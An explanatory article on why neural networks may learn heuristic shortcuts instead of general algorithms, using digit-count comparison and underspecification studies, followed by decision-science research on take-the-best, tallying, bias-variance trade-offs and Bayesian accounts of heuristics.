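# When training loss favors heuristic shortcuts over general reasoning algorithms

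## Why a shortcut and a general algorithm can reach the same training loss

In machine learning, a shortcut is a simple rule that scores well on the training data by relying on a regularity that may not hold elsewhere. A general algorithm is a procedure that gives the right answer on every valid input of a task, up to a stated size limit. A neural network can learn either one and reach the same, or almost the same, training loss, the usual measure of progress in training.

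A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network produces an answer to an example, a loss function scores how far that answer is from the correct one, and an optimizer shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score, a method called gradient descent. The training loss is the average score over the training data, and gradient descent uses no other information about what the engineers wanted. Most language models today are transformers, networks that take in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single digits) and alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one position to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

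For tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, the standard loss is cross-entropy. If the network gives the correct answer a probability p, the loss on that example is −ln p, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 when the network is fully confident in the correct answer, and ln 2, about 0.693, when it splits its probability evenly between the correct answer and one other.

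### Deciding which of two numbers is larger

Suppose a network receives two different whole numbers and must output the larger. *Recursion of Thought* (2023), a paper on teaching language models to split problems into smaller ones, writes out the general algorithm in three steps. The first step compares the numbers of digits. If those match, the second compares the leading digits. If those match too, the third applies the same procedure to the remaining digits. For 153 and 159, the lengths and the first two digits match, so 159 is larger because 9 is greater than 3.

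Suppose the training pairs come from a generator that picks the length of each number uniformly between 1 and 20 digits. About 5% of the pairs then have equal lengths. *Length is not all that matters* (García-Orza, Gutiérrez-Cordero and colleagues, 2022) points out that the longer of two natural numbers is always the larger. The rule "more digits wins, otherwise guess" therefore gets the other 95% of pairs right, plus half of the ties, for an accuracy of 97.5%. Its loss is zero on pairs of unequal length and ln 2 on the ties, which averages to 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035 nats per pair. A network that starts by giving both answers equal probability has a loss of 0.693 nats. Counting digits removes 95% of that loss, so a general comparison algorithm can reduce it by only another 0.035 nats.

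Extending the shortcut slightly removes most of the remaining guesses. A rule that also compares first digits when two numbers have the same length has to guess only when those digits match too, which happens in roughly one in nine same-length pairs. Each further digit it compares reduces the number of guesses by about a factor of ten.

| Rule | Accuracy on the training pairs | Training loss (nats) | Accuracy if every pair ties in length |
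|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 50% | 0.693 | 50% |
| More digits wins, otherwise guess | 97.5% | 0.035 | 50% |
| Digit count, then first digit, otherwise guess | 99.7% | 0.004 | 94% |
| Full comparison | 100% | 0 | 100% |

These figures depend on how the number pairs are generated as well as on the rules. If both numbers are drawn evenly from 1 to 9,999, about 82% of pairs tie in length, because most numbers in that range have four digits, and the digit-counting rule scores only 59%. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) dealt with the same effect in leading digits when they trained small transformers to compare four-digit numbers. Evenly drawn pairs seldom share their leading digits (about one in 900 shares the first three), so the hard cases are rare. They therefore also built a balanced training set, with fixed proportions of pairs that match in the first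 one, two, three or all four digits.

If the original generator produces only pairs of numbers that differ in length, digit counting and full comparison can both bring the training loss to zero. More data from the same generator will not distinguish between them, and once the loss is zero, gradient descent has no loss left to reduce.

### Heuristics, shortcuts, memorizing and algorithms

Digit counting is a heuristic, a rule that takes little computation, uses only part of the relevant information, and is right often enough to be useful. It becomes a shortcut when it lowers the training loss by relying on a regularity that may not hold in other data. Here, the regularity is that nearly all pairs differ in length. If every number in the training set had four digits, digit counting would not lower the loss.

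Memorizing means storing training examples, or whole training tasks, instead of learning a rule that covers new ones. A network with enough weights could store the answer to every training pair, and its training loss would then be perfect, just like that of a network that had learned the rule.

A bag of heuristics is a collection of rules, each covering some inputs, whose combined effects produce the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used the phrase in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* to describe the mechanism they found in several language models doing arithmetic. One neuron in Llama3-8B became active on subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. On 226 − 68, a number of similar neurons each raised the score of 158 slightly, and together they made it the highest-scoring answer.

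The four methods handle the pair 48,211 and 48,197 differently. The digit counter has to guess because both numbers have five digits. A memorizing network is right if the pair was in its training data and otherwise has to guess too. A bag of heuristics is right if enough of its rules happen to cover numbers in that range and most of those rules give the correct answer. The general algorithm gets this pair right by following the same procedure it uses for every other pair.

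A language model can combine parts that resemble a bag of heuristics into a whole that behaves much like a general algorithm. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) traces how the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two two-digit numbers. Some of its neurons compare the numbers only within limited ranges, and later neurons combine these local results into a nearly perfect comparison over the whole range.

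Digit counting is a useful example because its arithmetic is easy to follow, but it is a poor guess at how language models compare quantities. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) fitted simple models to predict how language models compare quantities with units. On borderline cases, features such as digit count and first digit explained at most 19% of the variation in behavior, compared with 75% for features based on the numerical and unit differences.

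### Why the loss leaves the choice open

The training loss is the average of −ln f(y | x) over inputs x drawn from the training distribution P, where f(y | x) is the probability that a network f gives to the correct answer y on input x. An input that never occurs under P does not affect this average, so two networks that agree on every input that does occur have the same loss, however much they differ on other inputs.

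The difference between a shortcut and a general algorithm becomes visible under distribution shift, when a model is used on data that differ from its training data. Data from the same source as the training set are in-distribution, and data from another source are out-of-distribution. Engineers routinely test a model on data held back from the training source. This test detects pure memorization, because the held-back examples are new to the model, but it does not detect a shortcut, because the regularity behind the shortcut also holds in the test data. According to *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), the training objective by definition underspecifies out-of-distribution performance, because it is computed only on in-distribution examples.

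How well each method does on new data depends on how the data shifts. If new pairs tie in length less often than the training pairs did, digit counting improves. If every new pair ties, digit counting falls to chance while full comparison stays perfect. An algorithm is general only for a set of valid inputs, and both methods fail when the inputs change from whole numbers to decimals. The general algorithm also starts by counting digits, so it would rank 1.45 above 1.5. *Inhibitory control and decimal number comparison in school-aged children* reports that children have trouble with this same pair, and traces part of the difficulty to the belief that more digits make a larger number.

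Much of the current vocabulary goes back to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that failures in computer vision, language processing and medicine were symptoms of one problem. For example, a pneumonia detector had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and did well by combining that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. They also trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape, position or the number of white pixels would each have been enough to classify the training images, and the network learned to use position. When the objects moved, its accuracy fell to chance.

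Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer language model on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Every such string obeys two rules: it has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. When given openings that already broke the ordering rule, such as "abaa", the model still balanced the letters 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs. Two further models, trained with an extra loss term that rewarded either good or bad behavior on such openings, reached the same minimal test loss but extrapolated very differently.

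A shortcut and a general algorithm reach exactly the same training loss only if the inputs that separate them never occur in training. A corpus as large as the web may contain some of these inputs, but if they are rare, the losses are still nearly equal. If one pair of numbers in a million had the same number of digits, full comparison would lower the average loss by only 0.0000007 nats relative to digit counting, far too little to notice on a loss curve. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In a simplified model of text, for any gap in loss, however small, some model comes within that gap of the ideal and yet gets the answer wrong after a long enough run of examples. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training finds them.

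Experiments suggest that ordinary training finds noticeably different solutions with the same score. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge how one sentence bears on another, varying only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% in-distribution, but their generalization to other data varied widely. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), ten models trained on addition all reached nearly zero loss but differed greatly in how well they added longer numbers. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found the same pattern in practical systems, including those for medical imaging and clinical risk prediction.

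### What decides among solutions with equal loss

When several functions reach the same training loss, which one training produces depends first on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favor some functions over others that fit the same data. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimizer. In their stars-and-moons example, changing the architecture would have been enough to avoid the shortcut based on position, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image and could not have used position.

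Simplicity bias, a much-studied inductive bias, favors functions that are simple in some stated sense, and the simplest function that fits the training data can be the wrong one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example with two marked points in a drawing of rings. In the positive training cases the points lie opposite each other on one ring, and in the negative cases they lie on separate rings. The intended rule measures whether the points are exactly half a ring apart, but checking only whether they share a ring is easier and fits every training case. Capacity, meaning the hardest instances an architecture can solve with any setting of its weights, also limits what a network can learn, because a network that cannot carry out the general algorithm can only fit the data with a method that takes less computation.

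Which solution a model learns can also depend on the scale of its starting weights. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with two attention layers to sort lists of 16 numbers, keeping the task and loss function the same throughout. The trained models sorted these lists perfectly, but some relied on the first attention layer alone and others on both, and only those that used both could sort longer lists. When both layers started with random weights of scale 0.01, 26% of 100 runs produced models that used both layers. Raising the second layer's starting scale to 0.013 increased this to 100%, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to zero.

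The one-layer solution fails in a similar way to digit counting. It cannot sort runs of consecutive integers, which are rare in short random lists but more common in longer ones. When the same researchers trained models to find the smallest number in a list, those that used one layer handled longer lists better, so simplicity did not predict which solution would hold up. These results come from tiny networks trained on artificial tasks, and Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether starting weights matter in the same way for large models trained on natural data.

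Architecture and training settings can also interact in irregular ways. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, using strings of parentheses that fitted two rules equally well, one that counts opening and closing marks and one that checks proper nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy in-distribution, but no one-layer model learned nesting. Weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small, pushed two-layer models toward nesting and three-layer models toward counting.

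Geirhos and colleagues showed how common shortcuts are, and later researchers studied when models learn them instead of general algorithms. Variety in the training data may be one factor. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that the boundary between memorizing and generalizing depends on how many distinct random processes generated the training sequences. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports experiments that paired particular tokens with particular roles during training and reversed the pairing in the test. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when the pairing had held without exception in training, while models with a larger vocabulary passed however consistent it had been.

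## When simple decision rules predict better than complex models

A heuristic can predict new cases better than a complex model that fits the known cases more closely. A learner that chose between the two by training loss alone would choose the worse predictor. Decision scientists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with small samples. Most of their tests measure in-distribution accuracy, not accuracy under the distribution shifts that expose a shortcut.

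### Take-the-best and tallying

Take-the-best and tallying are heuristics for deciding which of two options has more of some quantity, for instance which of two cities has the larger population. Both use cues, pieces of evidence such as whether a city has a major-league soccer team. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, introduced take-the-best, which has three steps:

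1. Rank the cues by validity, from highest to lowest.
2. Go down the ranking until a cue discriminates, meaning that the two options differ on it.
3. Choose the option which that cue favors and ignore the remaining cues. If no cue discriminates, guess.

A cue's validity is the share of known pairs it predicts correctly, among those where it discriminates. If exactly one city has a soccer team in 50 of the known pairs, and that city is the larger one in 40 of them, the cue's validity is 40/50, or 0.8.

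Tallying doesn't rank the cues. It uses only the direction of each cue, such as whether having a soccer team goes with a larger or smaller population. It counts the cues that favor each option, chooses the option with more, and guesses if the counts are equal.

Simple rules are usually compared with multiple linear regression, which multiplies every cue by a weight and adds up the results. It chooses the weights that minimize squared error on the known cases.

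Suppose City A has a major-league soccer team and City B doesn't, but City B has three other features that City A lacks. The table lists the cues in order of validity, with two possible sets of true weights.

| Cue | City A | City B | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer team | yes | no | 8 | 4 |
| University | no | yes | 4 | 3 |
| Airport | no | yes | 2 | 3 |
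| Trade fair | no | yes | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted sums | | | A 8, B 7 | A 4, B 8 |

Take-the-best picks A because it stops at the soccer-team cue, while tallying picks B because three cues favor B and only one favors A. If the cue weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the full weighted sum also picks A, so take-the-best loses nothing by ignoring the other three cues. If the weights are 4, 3, 3 and 2, the weighted sum picks B, and tallying gives the better answer.

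### When one cue can replace a weighted sum

Cue weights are noncompensatory when each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the cues are also yes-or-no, the later cues together can never outweigh the first one that differs between the two options. A weighted sum and take-the-best then make the same choice on every pair, provided that validity and weight rank the cues in the same order. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, credit the proof to Martignon and Hoffrage (2002).

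The weights 4, 3, 3 and 2 fail the condition, but take-the-best still usually chooses the same option as the weighted sum. Four yes-or-no cues allow 16 different profiles, which form 120 pairs. The two methods agree on 106 of these pairs and disagree on nine, including the pair of City A and City B. On the other five, the weighted sum gives both options the same score.

Part of this agreement comes from dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Tallying, take-the-best with any cue order, and any weighted sum with positive weights all choose the dominant option. One option dominates the other in 65 of the 120 pairs.

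Cumulative dominance is a looser relation. As the cues are added from most to least important, one option's running total must never be lower than the other's and must be higher at least once. *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek, 2013) illustrates this with two piles of coins. One has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and the other has 3, 5 and 1. The first pile does not dominate the second, because it has fewer fifty-cent coins. But its running totals are 6, 10 and 12, against 3, 8 and 9, so anyone who knows the order of the coins' values can tell that it is worth more without knowing the values themselves.

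Şimşek measured how common these structures are in 51 real data sets from fields such as biology, economics, medicine and sports. Each data set had 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 cues. The weights for each pair of objects came from a linear model trained on other objects. The analysis covered both the original data and a version that split each numerical cue at its median into high and low.

| Structure (average over data sets) | Original cues | High/low cues |
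|---|---|---|
| Pairs with dominance, or with equivalent options | 25% | 51% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance, or with equivalent options | 58% | 87% |
| Linear models with noncompensatory weights | not applicable | 17% |
| Pairs where the first discriminating cue agrees with the weighted sum | 83% | 93% |

Strictly noncompensatory weights are uncommon. In 32 of the 51 data sets, fewer than 1% of the fitted models had them. Martignon and Hoffrage had earlier found them in 3 of 20 data sets, in the order that take-the-best uses. Agreement on individual pairs is far more common, as in the example with 120 pairs. In the median data set, a rule that stopped at the first discriminating cue was 96% as accurate as the linear model on the original cues and 99.6% as accurate on the high/low cues.

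The one-cue rule did far worse than its average on some data sets. In one, with its original cues, it was only 51% as accurate as the linear model. In these tests, the rule also took the order and direction of its cues from the fitted linear model, but a real heuristic has to get them elsewhere. Şimşek therefore concludes only that heuristics can succeed by imitating a linear model in natural environments, not that they necessarily do.

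### Bias, variance and sample size

A heuristic can predict better than regression because regression has to estimate its weights from a sample, and a different sample would have given different weights. If the regression had the correct weights, a heuristic that only imitated its weighted sum could at best tie with it.

The bias-variance decomposition separates the resulting error into parts. Suppose a method learns from many different samples of the same size, and each time predicts the same new case. Its expected squared error is

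**expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise**

Bias is the difference between the method's average prediction and the true value. Variance is the average squared difference between the method's predictions and their average. Noise is the variation in the outcome that no method could predict.

Suppose the true value is 10 and there is no noise. A method that predicts 12 from every sample has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its expected squared error is 4. A method that predicts 7 from half the samples and 13 from the other half has no bias but a variance of 9, so its expected squared error is 9, and the biased method predicts better.

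Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, show the same effect with weather data. They took random samples of 30 days from London's temperatures in 2000 and fitted polynomials from degree 1 (a straight line) to degree 12. Higher-degree polynomials fit the sampled days more closely, but the error on the other days was smallest at degree 4 and grew at higher degrees. They then invented a location whose true temperature curve had degree 3, to measure bias directly. A curve of degree 2 cannot match that shape, so it is biased, but it predicted better than an unbiased curve of degree 10.

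More data reduces variance but not a fixed bias, so the better method can change as the sample grows. In a made-up example that leaves out the noise both methods share, regression has no bias and a variance of 60/n, where n is the number of known cases. A heuristic has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 10/n, for a total error of 1 + 10/n. With 20 cases, regression has an error of 3 and the heuristic 1.5. With 50 cases, both have an error of 1.2. With 200 cases, regression has an error of 0.3 and the heuristic 1.05.

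In this example, the crossing point is 50 divided by the heuristic's squared bias. If the heuristic agreed more closely with the true weights and its squared bias were 0.1, regression would need 500 cases to catch up. If the bias were zero, as it can be with noncompensatory weights, regression would never catch up. The structures Şimşek counted keep a heuristic's bias low, so its lower variance remains an advantage up to a larger number of cases. The formulas also suggest that variance alone cannot explain why a network keeps using a heuristic on inputs that have appeared millions of times in training, although it might explain this for rare inputs.

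The bias-variance decomposition is exact for squared error. A choice between two options, however, is either right or wrong, and an estimate can be far off and still put the options in the right order. Bias and variance still affect such choices, but their effects don't simply add together.

Heuristics have low variance largely because they have little to estimate. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) calculated how quickly a learner can find the direction of a single cue. Suppose the cue points to the right option in a share p of the pairs where it discriminates. After seeing one such pair, the learner has the direction right with probability p, so it decides the next pair correctly with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.8, this is 0.68, or 85% of the best possible accuracy of 0.8, and it rises to 0.74 after three pairs. For any p, one pair gives at least 83% of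 the best possible accuracy.

### Tests against regression and stronger models

In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that equal weights, and even random ones, could predict almost as well as multiple regression and sometimes better. The comparison was slightly unfair to regression because, as Gigerenzer and Brighton point out, the researchers tested only regression, and not equal weights, on data it had not seen.

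Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared two simple decision rules, take-the-best and tallying, with multiple regression on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, ten of them from a regression textbook. Every task was a choice between two objects. In one, the methods used cues that included writing scores to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The researchers used cross-validation, fitting each method to one part of the data and testing it on the rest. Regression fitted the known data best, but take-the-best got 71% of the new pairs right on average, compared with 69% for tallying and 68% for regression. Take-the-best also looked up an average of only 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two methods used 7.7.

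A lead of three percentage points over a weak method means little, and ordinary regression does badly when it has to estimate many weights from few cases. A standard remedy is regularization, which penalizes large weights. It improved the linear model's accuracy in most of Şimşek's 51 data sets, which included these 20, and by as much as 19% in some. But the average gain was only about 1%, so regularized regression would probably have narrowed the gap in the 1999 competition without closing it.

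Other researchers then tried stronger opponents. Chater and colleagues (2003) used the task of comparing German cities by population and set take-the-best against four methods:

- a three-layer neural network;
- a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the answer of the most similar known case;
- the generalized context model, which also judges new cases by their similarity to stored ones;
- C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions about their cues.

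Take-the-best matched or beat all four rival models when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, and did less well against them with larger samples. But the test set included the cities used for learning, which favored methods that overfit, or adapted to chance patterns in the sample. When Brighton (2006) repeated the analysis with cross-validation, take-the-best predicted better than the rival models at every sample size.

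In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (2012), Brighton and Gigerenzer present results for four of the 20 data sets: German city populations, house prices, mammal lifespans, and biodiversity on the Galápagos Islands. They compare take-the-best with nearest neighbor, two tree-building programs (C4.5 and CART), and a "greedy" version of take-the-best. Ordinary take-the-best did better than all of them at most or all sample sizes.

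The greedy version is the most informative of these comparisons because it differs from take-the-best in only one respect. Take-the-best calculates each cue's validity once, from all the pairs on which that cue discriminates. The greedy version picks the best cue, sets aside the pairs it decides, and recalculates the validity of the remaining cues on the pairs left over. This accounts for dependence between cues, but each new estimate is based on fewer pairs. On the full set of German cities, the greedy version fits slightly better, at 75.6% against 74.2%. On new cities, it is less accurate than take-the-best and about as accurate as the trees and the nearest-neighbor classifier.

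To find out why, Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments in which they knew the true relationship between the cues and the answer. In the first, the cues were all as strongly correlated with the answer as possible and differed only in how often they discriminated, and take-the-best predicted better than the greedy version. In the second, the cues were noncompensatory and unrelated to each other, and the greedy version predicted better, even though noncompensatory cues are the textbook case for take-the-best. Nearly all of the difference in both environments came from variance. The noncompensatory cues removed take-the-best's bias, but the greedy version had equally little bias and lower variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that ignoring the dependencies between cues usually lowers variance in natural environments, although Bayesian critics dispute that ignoring information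 is what helps.

The largest of these comparisons is less favorable to heuristics. Şimşek and Buckmann compared them with CART and logistic regression on 63 data sets, training each method on half of the objects and testing it on pairs drawn from the other half. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the cues to estimate the probability of each answer.

| Method | Average accuracy on new pairs |
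|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| CART | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Greedy take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Best single cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

Take-the-best no longer leads, and tallying has dropped from second place to last. But the differences are small. A rule that uses the same single cue for every decision comes within 1.3 percentage points of logistic regression.

The ranking changed when the methods had much less to learn from. Şimşek and Buckmann also gave the methods training pairs one at a time, never using an object twice, and found that tallying generally had the highest accuracy at the start. In 35 data sets, take-the-best was better than its greedy version at some sample sizes and never worse. In 22 there was no difference, often because the first cue was numerical and decided almost every pair. The greedy version was better at some sample sizes and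 never worse in only four data sets, and in the other two, the better method changed as the sample grew.

### The hiatus rule

Businesses have to decide which past customers are worth sending a catalogue. Gigerenzer (2016), in *Taking Heuristics Seriously*, describes the hiatus rule that managers at an airline used, which classifies customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for nine months and as active otherwise. The rule ignores how much customers have spent and how often they usually buy.

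Wübben and von Wangenheim (2008) compared such rules with the Pareto/NBD model, a standard statistical model in marketing. The model assumes that customers buy at random times, at a steady average rate, until they stop for good at some unobserved point. Both the buying rate and the chance of stopping differ between customers. Fitting the model to past purchases gives an estimate of how these rates vary, which the model uses to calculate the probability that each customer is still active. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) report in *The bias bias* that the researchers fitted the model to 40 weeks of transactions and tested its predictions on the next 40 weeks.

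| Business | Hiatus rule | Pareto/NBD model |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 77% | 74% |
| Apparel retailer | 83% | 75% |
| Online CD seller | 77% | 77% |

The figures are the percentages of customers each method classified correctly. The managers of each business had recommended the length of the hiatus, which was six months for the CD seller. Because they set it in advance, the rule had nothing to estimate from the 40 weeks of data, so in Gigerenzer's account it had bias but no variance. The managers' experience may have partly substituted for fitting. The heuristics did worse than the statistical models at predicting total future purchases across the whole customer base.

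Later evidence on the hiatus rule is mixed. Gigerenzer reports that tests at a dozen more companies gave the same result. But *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* found that the model's forecasts beat heuristics at predicting how many purchases a customer would make, identifying active customers, and picking out the customers who would end up in the top segments. The errors in predicting when a customer would next buy were too large for practical use.

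*Instant Customer Base Analysis*, a 2017 conference presentation, suggests that leaving out direct marketing and regular buying patterns may be why standard models such as Pareto/NBD fail to beat managers' rules. For example, someone who flies home every Christmas does not buy tickets at random times. If that explanation is right, some of the hiatus rule's success comes from the Pareto/NBD model's bias, and a model with more information about customers could predict better than the rule.

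### Conditions that favor simple rules

The amount of data per cue matters most consistently across these studies. Regression estimates a weight for every cue, so its variance grows with the number of cues and shrinks with the number of objects. In the 20-data-set competition, take-the-best beat regression by more when there were fewer objects per cue. Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) found that tallying does well against regression when there are roughly ten or fewer objects per cue.

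They also found that tallying did well when the outcome was hard to predict, meaning that a linear model explained at most half of its variation. Noise makes the best weights harder to estimate, but tallying requires only the correct direction for each cue.

Overlap between cues helps both heuristics. If a city's airport and its trade fair indicate much the same thing about its size, take-the-best loses little by using only one of them. But the regression weights for the two cues are hard to estimate, because one seldom appears without the other.

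The best heuristic depends on how much the cues differ in quality. Take-the-best does relatively well when a few cues are much better than the rest, as with the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. When the cues are of similar quality, it helps to consult more of them. Wang and colleagues note that a variant that stops only once two cues favor the same option then tends to do better than take-the-best, and tallying goes further by counting all the cues.

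Gigerenzer also gives instability as a reason to prefer simple rules, since a model closely fitted to past customers can go wrong when customers change their habits. He recommends a finely tuned probability model when all the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, as in roulette, because it will do better than a heuristic.

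## Whether simple rules win by ignoring information or by suiting their environment

Take-the-best can beat regression on small samples, but researchers disagree about why. Gigerenzer and Brighton hold that using less information and computation can in itself make predictions more accurate. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) argues that heuristics win because they contain strong assumptions that roughly suit the environment. If so, a model that makes the same assumptions less rigidly and uses all the data should predict better than the heuristic.

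### The argument for a moderate prior

In Bayesian inference, a learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible answers before any data arrive, and updates it as they do. The argument has four premises:

1. If a Bayesian learner's model matches the way the environment produces data, the learner can expect to lose nothing by using more information.
2. A simple rule can therefore beat a full-information model only if that model uses the data badly. Ordinary regression does so on small samples, because it effectively has no prior and trusts the sample too much.
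3. Tallying and take-the-best make the same choices as Bayesian models with infinitely strong priors.
4. Weakening the prior gives a continuous range of models, from the heuristic at one end to regression at the other. In many environments the cues differ in weight, but not without limit, so the best model should lie somewhere between the two.

The first two premises come from general Bayesian theory. Parpart and colleagues prove the third mathematically and test the fourth on data.

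### How a strong prior turns regression into tallying

The proof starts from ridge regression, a standard form of regularized regression. For each pair of options, a cue has the value +1 if it favors the first option, −1 if it favors the second, and 0 if the two are equal on it. The outcome is +1 or −1. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimize

**‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²**

Here y lists the outcomes, and X is a table with a row for each pair and a column for each cue. The first term is the squared error on the training pairs. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a penalty θ. With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression, and a larger θ pulls the weights closer to zero.

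The penalty is equivalent to a prior. Suppose each weight has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior with mean zero and variance η², and the outcomes contain Gaussian noise with variance σ². After the data arrive, the probability of a set of weights is proportional to

**exp(−‖y − Xw‖² / 2σ²) × exp(−‖w‖² / 2η²)**

Taking the negative logarithm of the posterior and multiplying by 2σ² gives the ridge objective, with θ = σ²/η². The ridge weights are the most probable weights given the data and this prior. A smaller η narrows the prior and increases the penalty.

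A very strong ridge penalty shrinks all the weights but does not make them equal. To get tallying, Parpart and colleagues also assume that the learner already knows each cue's direction. Their "half-ridge" model keeps only the half of the bell curve on the correct side of zero.

The average of this half-curve is η√(2/π), or about 0.8η, for every cue. When η is small, the training data shift each average by an amount proportional to η². As η shrinks, the differences between the weights therefore become negligible compared with the weights themselves, and the ratio of any two weights approaches one. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes a choice, so in the limit the model counts cues.

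For example, suppose the noise variance is 1 and two uncorrelated cues both discriminate in 20 training pairs. One cue is right in 18 pairs and the other in 12. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The table shows the average weights in the half-ridge model.

| Prior strength (1/η²) | Better cue | Weaker cue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 2.4 |
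| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.026 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.00258 | 0.00254 | 1.02 |

If a third cue has the same record as the weaker one, the better cue can outweigh both as long as the ratio is above two. At a strength of 1,000, the two weaker cues together outweigh the better one, as they would in tallying. By then, how often each cue was right in training has almost no effect on the model.

### How ignoring correlations leads to take-the-best

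The half-ridge model cannot produce take-the-best, which ranks cues by how well they did in training. To produce it, Parpart and colleagues built a second model whose prior suppresses information about covariance, the tendency of cues to vary together. Regression uses that information, while take-the-best evaluates each cue separately.

The second model makes one prediction of the outcome for each cue. In each prediction, the prior penalizes the weights on every cue except that prediction's own. With no penalty, every prediction matches that of ordinary regression. With an infinite penalty, each prediction uses only its own cue, with a weight of 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity. A cue that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.8.

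The model then follows the prediction with the largest absolute value. A cue that does not discriminate produces a prediction of zero, so under an infinite penalty the largest prediction comes from the most valid discriminating cue, and the model makes the same choice as take-the-best. If the model instead counts each prediction as one equal vote, it becomes tallying with directions learned from the data.

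A strong prior against covariance explains only part of take-the-best. It leads a Bayesian learner to judge each cue separately, but would not by itself make the learner stop at one cue. In the model, one cue decides the outcome because the researchers had it follow the largest prediction.

### Results on the 20 data sets

Parpart and colleagues tested the half-ridge model on the 20 data sets from the 1999 competition, using 10, 20 or 115 training pairs (two of the data sets were too small for 115). They tried 21 prior strengths and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. In every data set and at every training size, a prior of intermediate strength predicted better than directed tallying, the version of tallying that is given the cue directions in advance.

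Regression also beat directed tallying in these tests, unlike in 1999. Parpart and colleagues explain that regression was now given the cue directions too, so it could no longer give a cue the wrong sign. When they used the second model, which has to learn the directions, heuristics again beat ordinary regression in many data sets. With 10 or 20 training pairs, take-the-best did so in 18 of the 20 data sets and tallying in 11. An intermediate prior still performed best in all 20.

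The amount of training data affected the results as the bias-variance decomposition predicts. On the house-price data, which has 22 houses and ten cues, take-the-best beat ordinary regression after 20 training pairs but lost to it after 100.

These results support the fourth premise, with some qualifications. The range of models includes both extremes, so its best member had to do at least as well as both on the same test. The evidence is that it did better every time. But the researchers chose the best prior strength by its accuracy on the test pairs, while a real learner would have to choose it beforehand. The best strength stayed roughly the same as the training set grew, which would make that choice easier.

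### Heuristics as starting points for regression

Ridge regression pulls every weight toward zero, which amounts to assuming that no cue is useful until the data show otherwise. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, pulled the weights toward a heuristic instead, by minimizing

**‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w − w_prior‖²**

They first fitted the heuristic to the training data to get w_prior. For tallying, w_prior consists of equal weights with learned signs. For take-the-best, the weights double with each step up the validity ranking, which makes them in effect noncompensatory.

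They trained these models on 50 pairs from each of the same 20 data sets. As the penalty grew, the accuracy of ordinary ridge regression fell to chance, while the new models became more like their heuristics and stayed reasonably accurate. A prior made by shuffling the weights of a fitted regression did not protect accuracy in the same way, so the content of the heuristic mattered. But ordinary ridge regression did well at moderate penalties, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that extreme penalties may be uncommon in practice. The main benefit of the new models is therefore that they limit the loss of accuracy when θ is badly chosen.

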